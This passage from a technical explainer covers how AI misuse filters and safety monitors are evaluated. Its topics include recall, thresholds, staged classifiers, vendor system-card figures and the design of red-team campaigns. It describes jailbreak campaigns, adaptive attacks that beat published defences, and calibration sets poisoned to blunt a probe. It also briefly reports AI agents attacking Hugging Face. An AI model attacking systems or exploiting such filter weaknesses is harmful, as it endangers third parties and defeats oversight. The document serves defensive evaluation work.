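Estimates from different dates may not be comparable either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) predicted that 99.9534% of that model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which leaves about 47 violations per 100,000. The later figure of 8.6 is about four-fifths lower, but some or all of the difference may come from the method, because OpenAI changed its simulation considerably between the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards.

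### Planted items, reports and saved attacks

The owner can plant forbidden requests instead of searching for forbidden exchanges. Staff send the requests through ordinary accounts and check which ones the filter flags. If it flags 180 of 200, its recall on planted requests is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 93%.

Planting forbidden requests in live traffic tests the service as it actually runs. If staff send them through every route customers use, the planted requests can reveal faults that a laboratory test set can't, such as a filter that somebody has switched off for one group of customers or flags that never reach the review queue. The owner has to keep a private list of the planted requests and subtract them from every other count, because 200 of them would triple the day's forbidden traffic.

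This estimate depends on planted requests resembling real ones. Staff who know the policy well may write requests that state the forbidden purpose too clearly, which would make recall look too high. An owner can reduce this problem by copying the style of real misses, but can't copy kinds of misuse that nobody has noticed yet.

OpenAI's test of its enforcement process with red-team traffic amounted to planting whole accounts. The process caught them all, but OpenAI doesn't say how many there were. If there were 16, the number in its expert red-team campaign, a perfect result would still be consistent with missing about one account in six. (For samples this small, the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/16), is better than the rule of three.)

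Outside reports can reveal misses that no internal method would find. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI monitors social media, pays selected researchers for universal jailbreaks through a bug bounty, and looks for jailbreaks in production traffic. A team then checks whether each jailbreak can be reproduced and whether OpenAI's systems missed it. The classifier's owner can then fix the confirmed misses and add them to the test set.

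Nobody can calculate recall from reports, because nobody knows how many misses went unreported. The number of reports also depends on who is harmed. Somebody who receives a threatening message that a model wrote has a reason to complain, but somebody who gets help growing a pathogen is unlikely to report it. A month without reports could therefore mean that a harassment filter is working, but it would be very weak evidence that a biology filter is.

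Investigations are more informative because they supply a complete case. Suppose the police tell the owner that a customer used the model to plan a crime. Investigators read all of that account's exchanges, find 40 forbidden ones, and see that the filter flagged 31 of them. The filter's recall was 78% for this customer, whose habits may be unusual. The tip also has to come from outside, because investigations prompted by the filter's own flags exclude everyone it missed completely.

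OpenAI ran this kind of check after its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Based on retrospective testing, it believes that the safeguards it had in production at the time would have prevented the incident. But this is only one incident, and safeguards that would have prevented it could still have almost any recall on other attacks.

Owners can also run the filter on saved attacks, which takes little work and is easy to repeat after every change. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a jailbreaking campaign on a public platform run by the company Gray Swan. Participants made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, which fell into six groups by technique. OpenAI reviewed ten examples from each group and found that its monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two were grading errors, so the monitor would have blocked every real jailbreak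 in the sample.

If the 58 examples were independent, the rule of three would put recall on such attacks above about 95%. But examples in the same group share a technique, and a monitor that catches one will probably catch the rest. If each group counts as a single observation, there are only six, and the monitor could still miss nearly 40% of techniques. The right bound is probably somewhere between these two. If the groups differ in size, the ten examples per group also need weights, for the same reason as in sampling by score.

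Recall on saved attacks can also underestimate a classifier's recall on real traffic. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI tested its second-stage monitor partly on jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The earlier version's recall on those jailbreaks would be zero by definition, so they are harder to catch than a typical attack on it. Whether recall on saved attacks is too high or too low, it doesn't measure how well the current filter catches people who adapt to it.

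### What OpenAI's system cards report

Since 2025, OpenAI has reported recall in several forms in its system cards, the safety reports developers publish with their models, and the figures are less comparable than they look.

| What OpenAI or its tester measured | Result | Cases used |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, topic classifier | 96.0% recall, 73.7% precision | Exchanges resembling production traffic, with synthetic labels |
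| ChatGPT agent, second-stage monitor | 83.8% recall, 64.7% precision | Borderline cases and past misses, labelled by biologists |
| GPT-5.6, whole monitor, biology | 94.8% recall | Difficult cases from traffic and investigations, plus synthetic ones |
| GPT-5.6, whole monitor, cybersecurity | 80.6% recall | The same kinds of case |
| GPT-6 Astra, model and safeguards together, biology | 82.9% of harmful requests refused | An outside organisation's test |

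The 96.0% in the first row mostly reflects where OpenAI chose to set the threshold. It also measures agreement with synthetic labels.

ChatGPT agent's monitoring catches a dangerous exchange only if both stages flag it, since the second stage checks only what the topic classifier escalates. If the two recall figures applied to the same exchanges and the errors were independent, the two stages together would catch 0.96 × 0.838, or about 80%, of dangerous exchanges. However, the figures come from different datasets. Dangerous requests might be easier to recognise as biology than ordinary biology requests, or harder if the sender disguises them. The system card doesn't report recall for the two stages together.

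Readers also can't work out how often the second-stage monitor blocks harmless biology, because OpenAI doesn't say how much of the test set was harmful. The monitor's 83.8% recall and 64.7% precision imply that it flagged about 46% of the harmless cases if half the test set was harmful, but about 5% if a tenth was.

OpenAI used the same monitoring models for GPT-5, so it reprinted these results instead of testing the models again. But a filter's recall also depends on the exchanges it screens. GPT-5's answers differ from ChatGPT agent's, and OpenAI offered GPT-5 to software developers through an API, which ChatGPT agent didn't have. The recall measured for ChatGPT agent might have carried over to GPT-5, but the reprinted figures don't show whether it did.

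In March 2026, the GPT-5.4 card described a similar two-stage monitor for cybersecurity. OpenAI gave neither recall nor precision for it.

The GPT-5.6 card is better in one important way, because it reports recall for the whole system rather than for separate stages. OpenAI also explains why it mixed its sources. It took borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from traffic, got conversations the system ought to catch from its investigators, and used synthetic examples to cover behaviour that hadn't appeared in production. Experts in biology and cybersecurity checked the cases.

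However, the section on the monitor doesn't report the number of cases, the share from each source, or any measure of false positives. The uncertainty in the 94.8% recall depends on the number of cases. Its confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98% with 100 cases and from 93% to 96% with 1,000. Without a false positive rate, readers can't tell whether the monitor is selective or blocks most biology requests.

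It is also unclear which model the figures describe. The two larger sizes of GPT-5.6 have classifiers that read the model's internal activations, but the smallest, Luna, doesn't. The card gives one set of recall figures for all three sizes. If OpenAI measured them on the flagship, Luna's recall could be lower.

The monitor caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity test cases, which means it missed almost four times as large a share of them as of the biology cases. Part of that gap may come from the cases themselves, since the card doesn't establish that the two sets were equally hard. The 19.4% miss rate also doesn't mean that a fifth of all forbidden cyber requests get through, because the test cases were deliberately difficult and the model itself would refuse some of the requests that the monitor missed.

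OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the monitor's test cases in the same terms as the GPT-5.6 card. It also reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested whether the model and its safeguards together refused harmful biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had refused 66.2% and allowed 99%.

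SecureBio's 66.2% is hard to reconcile with the 94.8% recall that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6's biology monitor. SecureBio's figure should have been higher, because SecureBio counted not only blocks but also the model's own refusals and answers that avoided the substance of the request. Most likely, SecureBio and OpenAI disagree about what a model should refuse. OpenAI notes that the non-refusals in SecureBio's earlier assessment of Sol varied in risk. Some of the remaining 33.8% may therefore have been answers that OpenAI's policy permits and its monitor was right to pass.

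Anthropic's figures use different denominators again. The figure of over 99% is its retrained cyber classifier's recall on one known attack, and the 78% is self-assessment's recall on exchanges another classifier flagged. Neither figure shows whether Anthropic's filters miss more or less than OpenAI's. A fair comparison would require running both companies' filters on the same exchanges, labeling those exchanges under one policy, and reporting a false positive rate with each recall figure.

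## Setting the threshold and comparing filters

The invented filter's 90% recall and 0.1% false positive rate apply at only one threshold. If the owner moves the threshold, the filter produces a different pair of figures. Anyone comparing two filters therefore has to know which threshold each one used.

### Moving the threshold

Suppose the filter gives every exchange a score between 0 and 1, and the owner has been flagging everything above 0.5. The table gives a day's results at six thresholds. The last column compares each row with the one above it.

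| Threshold | Caught, of 100 | False positives | False positive rate | Extra false positives per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 100 | 0.01% | |
| 0.7 | 80 | 400 | 0.04% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 60 |
| 0.4 | 95 | 4,000 | 0.4% | 600 |
| 0.3 | 98 | 11,000 | 1.1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 100,000 | 10% | 89,000 |

Each additional harmful item caught adds more false positives than the last. Of these thresholds, only 0.5 meets the owner's written requirement of at least 85% recall and at most 0.15% false positives.

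Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better classifier can reduce both. The prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, because the researchers had designed it and set its thresholds for robustness. An improved version had a false positive rate of about 1.74% and let through fewer of the saved attacks, but red-teamers had written those attacks against the prototype, so the comparison may favour the newer version.

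A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a random forbidden exchange scores higher than a random permitted one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the invented filter, the area is about 0.99.

When harm is rare, most of that area comes from thresholds nobody would use. The first five rows of the table all fall in the leftmost 1.1% of the graph. A filter that caught nothing until its false positive rate reached 1%, and then caught everything, would also have an area of 0.99. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would catch none of the day's 100 forbidden exchanges, while the invented filter would catch 90. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) avoids this problem by measuring the area only over false positive rates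 that might be usable.

Real detectors have the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors, which read a model's internal signals, on twelve families of jailbreak. In some cases a detector had a large area under the curve but caught few attacks from a particular family at a strict false positive rate. The paper recommends reporting the detection rate for each family at a stated low false positive rate.

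A precision-recall curve makes the burden of false positives easier to see. On the invented service, precision falls from 38% at a threshold of 0.9 to 8% at 0.5 and 0.9% at 0.3. But the curve, like precision, depends on the prevalence in the test set. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that the measured curve is imprecise when the sample is small and one class is rare.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the area under the precision-recall curve is not always the better measure when one class is rare, contrary to a common claim that it found in 424 papers. When a harmful item scores just below a harmless one, swapping their scores raises the area under the ROC curve by the same amount whether the scores are high or low, but it raises the precision-recall area more when they are high. The paper therefore recommends the ROC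 area when misses do serious harm and the precision-recall area when false positives do.

This advice assumes that the owner will choose a low threshold when misses are serious. But a safety filter on a busy service often has a high threshold even though its misses are serious, because the owner can't tolerate many false positives. An owner who knows what false positive rate is tolerable can ignore the areas under both curves and compare the filters' recall at that rate.

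### What F1 and accuracy reward

F1 combines precision and recall, and it can be calculated from counts:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + false positives + misses)

This formula weights false positives and misses equally, so which threshold looks best depends largely on how much of the test set is forbidden. The table gives the invented filter's F1 on live traffic and on a test set that is half forbidden.

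| Threshold | F1, live traffic | F1, balanced test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 46% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 28% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 5% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 95% |

On live traffic, F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.9, where the filter misses 40 of the 100 forbidden exchanges. On the balanced set, it is highest at 0.3, which would produce 11,000 false positives a day. Neither threshold meets the written requirement. F1 can misrank two different filters in the same way, since a filter may score well only because its threshold happens to suit the test set.

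*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) chooses its thresholds by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. Because most real prompts are harmless, it also reports the share of attacks caught at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. These figures are more useful than macro-F1, although even 1% is ten times the invented filter's false positive rate.

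Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, which is why a filter that never flags anything scores so well on it. Of the thresholds in the table, 0.9 has the highest accuracy, with 140 errors a day compared with 1,010 at 0.5.

### A cost rule

The owner can instead decide how many false positives would be worth accepting to prevent one miss. If a miss costs Cₘ and a false positive costs C_f, this number is R = Cₘ ÷ C_f, and the total to minimise is:

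daily cost = misses × Cₘ + false positives × C_f

The owner should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra catch adds fewer than R false positives. If R is 200, the owner in the invented example should stop at 0.5. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 60 false positives per extra catch, which is under the limit, but lowering it further to 0.4 adds 600 per extra catch. Any R between 60 and 600 gives the same answer, so a rough estimate of R is enough.

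The calculation is shorter for filters whose scores are true probabilities. If an exchange has probability p of being forbidden, flagging it is worthwhile when p × Cₘ is greater than (1 − p) × C_f, or when p is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + R). For an R of 200, that is about 0.5%. But a score is rarely a true probability on live traffic, so counting errors at several thresholds is safer. Of the 610 exchanges that the invented filter scores between 0.5 and 0.7, only 10 are forbidden, or 1.6%.

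Some standard rules for setting the threshold imply a value of R that the owner never chose. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) uses Youden's J, which picks the threshold with the largest gap between recall and false positive rate. On the invented service, one percentage point of recall is 1 exchange and one percentage point of the false positive rate is about 10,000 exchanges. Youden's J therefore gives one miss the same weight as about 10,000 false positives, and it would select a threshold of 0.3.

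### When a miss could be catastrophic

R is much harder to estimate if a miss might help somebody kill thousands of people. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a miss does as much harm as 10 false positives and a 1% chance that it does as much harm as a million. The average is about 10,000, which gives a threshold of 0.3. An owner who used only the most likely value, 10, would choose a threshold of 0.9 or higher.

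The average is the right number to use, but it depends almost entirely on the 1% chance of the worst case. If that chance were 0.1%, the average would be about 1,000 and the rule would select 0.4. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to tell 1% from 0.1%.

The owner can then limit false positives directly and catch as much as possible within the limit. For its 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers, Anthropic tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers. It chose the pair that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under three limits:

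- at most 0.5% more than the unguarded model on multi-turn WildChat conversations
- at most 5% in total on single-turn WildChat queries
- at most 5% more than the unguarded model on OR-Bench, the set of harmless prompts that look harmful

A limit still implies a judgment about how many false positives one more catch justifies. By refusing to go above 0.15%, the hypothetical owner decides that one more catch does not justify 600 false positives. Writing that number down lets other people object to it.

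Reducing the harm from each false positive also helps. If falling back to a weaker model does a tenth as much harm to a user as a refusal, R rises from 200 to 2,000, and the owner can lower the threshold to 0.4. If the remaining misses are still unacceptable, no threshold will solve the problem, and the owner has to restrict who can use the model or withhold the capability.

A threshold low enough to catch every harmful item in the test set depends entirely on the lowest-scoring harmful item, so one wrong label could multiply the false positives. Kezins and colleagues tried such a threshold and called it "pessimistic".

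A filter that catches every test item may still miss similar items. The researchers drew boxes around three classifiers' internal representations of known harmful prompts. In every configuration, they proved that a box contained points scoring below even the pessimistic threshold. They couldn't turn those points back into text, so nobody knows whether a real prompt would produce one.

### Why thresholds need resetting

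A threshold that flags 0.1% of one set of harmless exchanges may flag a much larger share of another. Tehabsim and colleagues set a detector called MTK to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, it flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on which of four language models it was used with. They set each threshold using only 200 Dolly prompts, about ten of which were flagged, but sampling error alone wouldn't explain rates that high.

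A very strict threshold can still produce false positives on new kinds of task. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), which studies filters that judge AI agents by text similarity, describes thresholds that flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models. On new kinds of harmless task, the filter flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from the other. For the first model, the stricter threshold also reduced recall from 11 of 19 harmful cases to 1 of 19.

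Updating the protected model can have the same effect on a probe, because the probe reads that model's activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the underlying model. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 140,000 more false positives a day on a service with a million daily exchanges. The ROC area never changed by more than 0.0058, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed these shifts.

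To correct the threshold after each update, the owner rescores a fixed set of harmless prompts and moves the threshold until the filter flags the intended share. Shire and Kim tested this in nine comparisons, and it restored the false positive rate without new labels.

However, the stored prompts need protection. With 1,000 of them and a 1% target, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. When the researchers replaced 1% of the set with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

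### Comparing filters at the same flag rate

To compare filters fairly, the owner sets them to burden users equally. The owner runs every filter on the same harmless exchanges, ideally from the service's own traffic, and sets each threshold so that every filter flags the same share. To flag 0.1% of 100,000 exchanges, for example, the owner sets each threshold so that 100 exchanges score above it. The owner then runs the filters at these thresholds on the same forbidden exchanges and counts how many each one misses.

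Suppose a supplier offers the invented owner a filter that catches 480 of the 500 undisguised forbidden exchanges in the test set, or 96%, while the owner's own filter catches 450. At its default threshold, the supplier's filter also flags 1% of harmless traffic, ten times as much as the owner's filter. When the owner raises the threshold on the supplier's filter so that it flags 0.1% of harmless traffic, it catches 420 of the forbidden exchanges.

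Because both filters were tested on the same 500 exchanges, the owner can compare them on the exchanges where their results differ. If both filters catch the same 390, the invented filter alone catches another 60 and the supplier's alone catches another 30. Two equally good filters would produce a split at least that uneven in only about two of every thousand tests, so the invented filter is probably better at this rate.

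The result might differ at another false positive rate, because the two ROC curves can cross. An owner who plans to flag 0.1% of harmless traffic should therefore compare filters at 0.1%. If one filter gives only a yes or a no and can't be adjusted, the owner can set the adjustable filter to match its false positive rate.

The exchanges used to set the thresholds also have to be harmless. If each filter is set to flag 0.1% of them but 0.05% are forbidden, a filter that catches all the forbidden ones has only 0.05% left for false positives, so the comparison penalises it for catching them.

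Cunningham and colleagues used this method to compare classifiers on saved red-team attacks, setting each to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Matching the rates removes the most common source of unfairness, but it leaves several things untested, including whether the rates still match in production. Two of their systems with the same 0.1% setting refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic.

Two classifiers with equal rates on WildChat may also have different rates on a particular subject. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Testing on saved attacks also doesn't show how well each classifier would do against somebody who adapts to it.

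### Four Anthropic systems

Cunningham and colleagues also compare four complete systems on cost and refusals. They report cost relative to the first system, which Anthropic built in the style of its 2025 classifiers.

| System | Protected model | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
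| Two classifiers in stages | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Compute use fell dramatically, but refusals fell less than people often suggest. They compare the final 0.050% with the 0.38% from Anthropic's 2025 paper, which suggests a drop of nearly 90%. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals when Anthropic added classifiers covering only chemical weapons to an older Claude model, not the refusal rate of any system in this table.

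The final system refused about a third less often than the first system in the table, but 32% more often than the second and 39% more often than the third. On a million exchanges, it would refuse 500 and the third system 360. An owner might well accept the 140 extra refusals for a system that needs an eighth of the computation, especially as red-teamers also found serious weaknesses in it at the lowest rate. But a reader who sees only the 0.38% wouldn't know that Anthropic had made this trade.

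Even these comparisons are rough. The systems protected different models at different times, so their users may have asked for different things. The paper is also unclear about which period the refusal rates cover. A caption attributes the rates to the first week after each system's deployment, but the main text attributes the final 0.05% to the month-long shadow deployment.

### Filters in stages

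Most of the saving came from arranging the filter in stages, so that the expensive classifier reads only what a cheaper one escalates. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂ and the first escalates a share e, the average cost is:

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

In the third Anthropic system, the first stage uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. The total is therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so cutting its compute by a given percentage would save more than cutting escalations by the same percentage.

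The final system replaces the first classifier with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the largest version of Gemma 3, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one), compared with about 8 billion for a small version of Gemma run as a separate classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise describes this efficiency as central to proposals for misuse filters that use little compute. Because the first stage needs almost no compute and 5.5% of traffic is escalated, the system uses about 0.055 times the compute of running the second stage on all traffic. That is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the fall from 27.8 to 3.5 in the table.

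The filter flags an exchange only if both stages do, as in OpenAI's monitor for ChatGPT agent. This lowers recall, but it lowers the false positive rate by a much larger proportion. Suppose the hypothetical owner's first stage has 98% recall and flags 5% of permitted exchanges, and the second stage, run alone, has 92% recall and flags 2%. If their errors are independent, the combined filter has about 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%.

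The two stages' errors probably aren't independent. If the second stage wrongly flags only exchanges that the first stage also flags, the false positive rate is 2%, twenty times higher than if the errors were independent. Shared misses are less of a problem. If the second stage would also have missed every exchange the first stage misses, recall rises slightly to 92%. The owner should therefore check above all whether the second stage clears the harmless exchanges that the first one flagged.

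Flagging an exchange when either filter flags it reverses this, because the misses they share then matter most. The invented filter and the supplier's together catch 480 of the 500 forbidden exchanges, or 96%. They may also flag up to 0.2% of harmless traffic, so the owner should compare them with the invented filter alone, set to flag 0.2% of harmless traffic. According to the first table in this section, its recall at that setting is between 90% and 95%. The combination is probably better, but by much less than the full rise from 90% to 96%.

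A third method is to combine the scores. For escalated exchanges, the final Anthropic system uses 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Averaging helps when the two scores go wrong on different exchanges. If both have random errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their plain average is:

σ² × (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

Averaging removes only 5% of the variance when the correlation is 0.9, and 35% when it is 0.3. This fits what Cunningham and colleagues found. Two separate classifiers ranked attacks similarly, and combining them helped only modestly. The probe's ranking differed more from the classifier's, and combining those two worked best. A combined score needs a new threshold, which the researchers set at the same 0.1% as for the single classifiers.

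### Running the system with and without the filter

Recall includes requests that the protected model would have refused anyway. To find out what the filter adds, the owner sends the same requests through the model with the filter on and off, and a grader reads what the user would have received. A model's answers to the same request vary, so each request needs several tries. The owner should do this in a closed test environment, because switching the filter off for real users would leave the service unprotected.

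Graders should read the delivered text instead of relying on the filter's log. During Anthropic's 2025 red-teaming, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and those answers would have appeared in the log as caught.

Testing one layer at a time shows where the protection comes from. *Constitutional Classifiers* does this with a random tenth of the prompts from its red-teaming programme:

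| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None (a model trained only to be helpful) | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier prevented the most, but how much each filter appears to prevent depends on the order in which the researchers added them. They added the output classifier last, so it could stop only what the input classifier had let through.

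The choice of attacks affects the result even more. Without a filter, 14% of these red-team attacks succeeded against Anthropic's safety-trained model, compared with 86% of the synthetic attacks in the same paper. A filter could therefore lower the success rate by at most 14 percentage points on the red-team attacks, but by up to 86 on the synthetic ones. Anthropic had removed synthetic prompts that failed even against a model without safety training. The red-teamers had often reworded questions so heavily to get past the filter that an unprotected model probably wouldn't have given the forbidden answer either.

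Suppose the owner in our invented example replays the day's 90 catches without the filter, and the model refuses 80 of them. The filter then prevents only 10 answers a day, with about 100 false positives for each. The rule for setting the threshold should also count prevented answers instead of catches. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 added 60 false positives per extra catch. If only one in nine of those catches prevents an answer, that is 540 false positives per prevented answer. An owner with an R of 200 should go back to 0.7, because 540 is above that limit.

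Before doing so, the owner should test whether the one-in-nine rate also holds for the exchanges between those two thresholds. Karne's results suggest that the lower-scoring exchanges may contain a higher proportion of requests that the model would answer. The 10 misses may also contain a higher proportion. If the model would answer 8 of them, 18 harmful answers a day would reach users without the filter. The filter would stop 10 of those 18, or 56%, even though its recall is 90%.

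The model would also have refused some of the harmless exchanges without the filter. On chemistry conversations from WildChat, Anthropic's model refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. If the model in the invented example would have refused 200 of the 1,000 false positives anyway, the filter adds 800, which is 80 for each answer it prevents instead of 100.

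## Running a red team against the filter

An attacker sends a request, sees whether the service answered, refused or switched to a weaker model, and changes the next request accordingly. A saved attack stays the same whatever the filter does, so recall on saved attacks doesn't measure how well the filter catches attackers who adapt.

Feedback can greatly shorten an attacker's search. Suppose that getting past a filter takes five correct choices, with ten options each. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt worked may have to try all 100,000 combinations. An attacker who learns whether each choice was right before making the next needs at most 50 tries. Most real filters are somewhere in between, since even a plain refusal gives the attacker some information.

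In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences and found that attackers who adapted to each defence got past all of them. Most of these defences had shown near-zero attack success in their original evaluations.

A filter that fails on saved attacks needs no further testing. One that passes must still meet the hypothetical owner's third requirement, which is that ten red-teamers with a novice's resources find no universal jailbreak in 80 hours each. Testing this takes people who can change their attacks in response to what the filter does.

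### Who attacks, and what they attack

In-house staff can start red teaming at once and already know the system, but they tend to share the builders' assumptions about where it is weak. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, therefore recommends separating the red team from the people who develop the safeguards, using either an independent internal group or outside partners.

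Staff may not want to succeed, either. Clymer and colleagues point out that an employee with shares in the company gains from a launch, which a successful attack might delay. Their hypothetical developer uses contractors, hired for their record of evading safeguards, and members of the public in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays for reported weaknesses. The contractors ensure the testers are at least as skilled as the attackers in the claim. The bounty adds variety, because people with different backgrounds try different attacks.

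Outside institutes can supply specialists whom the developer doesn't employ. The UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI all attacked versions of Anthropic's recent classifiers. Automated tools can make many more attempts than people and repeat them after each update, but they search only where their designers set them up to search. The best results may come from experts who use such tools, as they did with one of the Anthropic systems described below.

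The owner also has to decide whether the red team attacks the whole service or the filter alone. Testing the whole service is right when the requirement is about the service. But if the protected model has its own safety training, an attack may fail because the model refused, even though the filter missed it. To test the filter alone, the owner can put it in front of a model that would answer anything, in a closed environment.

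### Access and feedback

A red team has fewer people and less time than all the attackers who may try the filter after launch. Giving the team extra advantages can make up for some of that. Google DeepMind suggests full knowledge of the safeguards, or looser thresholds that make the system easier to attack.

Suppose the filter's owner loosens the threshold from the deployed value of 0.5 to 0.7 for the test. If the red team still fails, it would probably also have failed at 0.5. If it succeeds, the owner has to repeat the attack at 0.5 to find out whether the deployed filter has the same weakness.

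Clymer and colleagues say testers should get at least the access and resources a novice attacker would have. Testers can send any input, tackle the questions in any order, and use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards at launch, the red team needs that description beforehand.

How much testers learn about their answers matters as much. An amateur who gets instructions from a model usually can't tell whether they are correct without trying to follow them. A tester with a grader finds out in minutes. Clymer and colleagues compare three arrangements:

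- Testers don't know the correct answer and lose points for each wrong submission. This is the most realistic, because acting on wrong information would cost a real attacker time.
- Testers don't know the correct answer but can submit without penalty, at most once every five minutes.
- Testers know the correct answer from the start and can see exactly where the model's version falls short.

Each arrangement makes the testers' task easier than the one before, so the third is the hardest test for the filter. Clymer and colleagues choose the second. The first works only if testers don't know the answers, which is less likely when they have seen the questions before or can look up the answers.

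Account bans are awkward to include because a tester whom the service bans every hour spends the day opening accounts instead of looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues let testers carry on, tell them when they would have been banned, and add the time needed to get a new account to their recorded time for each ban. A second team measures that time by trying to get new accounts, and experts adjust it for illegal methods the team can't use. If a tester worked for 40 hours and would have been banned 12 times, and a new account takes three hours to get, the attack counts as 76 hours.

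The owner must also choose whether to repair the filter during the test. Testing a frozen filter measures one known version. But a service that repairs weaknesses daily may be harder to exploit than a frozen copy, because an attacker would have only a short time to use each discovery. The developer described by Clymer and colleagues updates its safeguards every 24 hours in deployment. In the test, it also updates them whenever a tester has obtained three answers, assuming that a novice couldn't use more than three in a day.

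### Target questions

A fixed list of questions lets the filter's owner compare testers and, later, filters. Without one, a tester could count anything the filter let through as a success.

The questions should be ones that an attacker would need answered. *Constitutional Classifiers* recommends this after finding that some questions were far easier to get answered than others. In Anthropic's first programme, only four reports contained an answer to the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest, counting answers with at least half of an unprotected model's detail. The same filter would have looked much weaker if all the questions had been like the easiest one.

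Asking truly dangerous questions would mean paying people to produce dangerous answers, so Anthropic chose questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics whose answers were not themselves hazardous. The filter has to treat these substitute questions as forbidden, or the test measures nothing. Their answers may also be available elsewhere, so the grader has to check that the information came from the model and not from the tester.

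As with the test set, the engineers who train the filter shouldn't see the list. Long-running programmes also need new questions. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of their eight between campaigns and gave the retired ones to participants for practice.

### Time and pay

The length of a test can decide its result. In Anthropic's public demonstration, nobody got through all the questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. If the event had lasted only five days, Anthropic would have reported no complete success. An owner should therefore fix the length in advance and record whether and when participants get through each question.

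Clymer and colleagues use those records to plot the number of questions each tester has answered against hours spent. Two testers may each have answered four questions after 80 hours, but if one spent 20 hours on each question and the other answered all four in the last ten minutes, the second has probably found a method they can reuse.

The hours that participants spend on red teaming are hard to measure. Anthropic estimated them for its first programme by dividing the period into short intervals and counting those in which a participant sent at least one query. It chose the interval length so that the estimates matched the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. Those participants may have overstated their hours, so the estimated total may be too high.

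Pay affects who takes part and what they look for. If a bounty hunter expects a 2% chance of winning $15,000, the prize is worth $300 to them, which is poor pay for a week's work. Smaller rewards for partial success keep people going, but also encourage them to collect easy answers instead of looking for one strategy that works on every question. Clymer and colleagues pay contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for success, and stop using those who do much worse than the others.

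Anthropic's first programme paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. Participants qualified for payment once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to improve it further. *Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. For later campaigns, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions, and added 5% for each answer with at least three-quarters of the unprotected model's detail.

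### Grading against an unprotected model

A model that responds to a forbidden question hasn't necessarily answered it. The response might be vague, wrong or about something else. Anthropic's graders therefore compare each response with what the attacker could have got from a model with no safeguards:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers each target question several times.
2. A language model picks out the specific points that recur in those answers, leaves out general knowledge and safety advice, and makes a scoring list, or rubric.
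3. Another language model checks which of those points appear in the tester's response.
4. The response passes if its score is at least half of the unprotected model's average.

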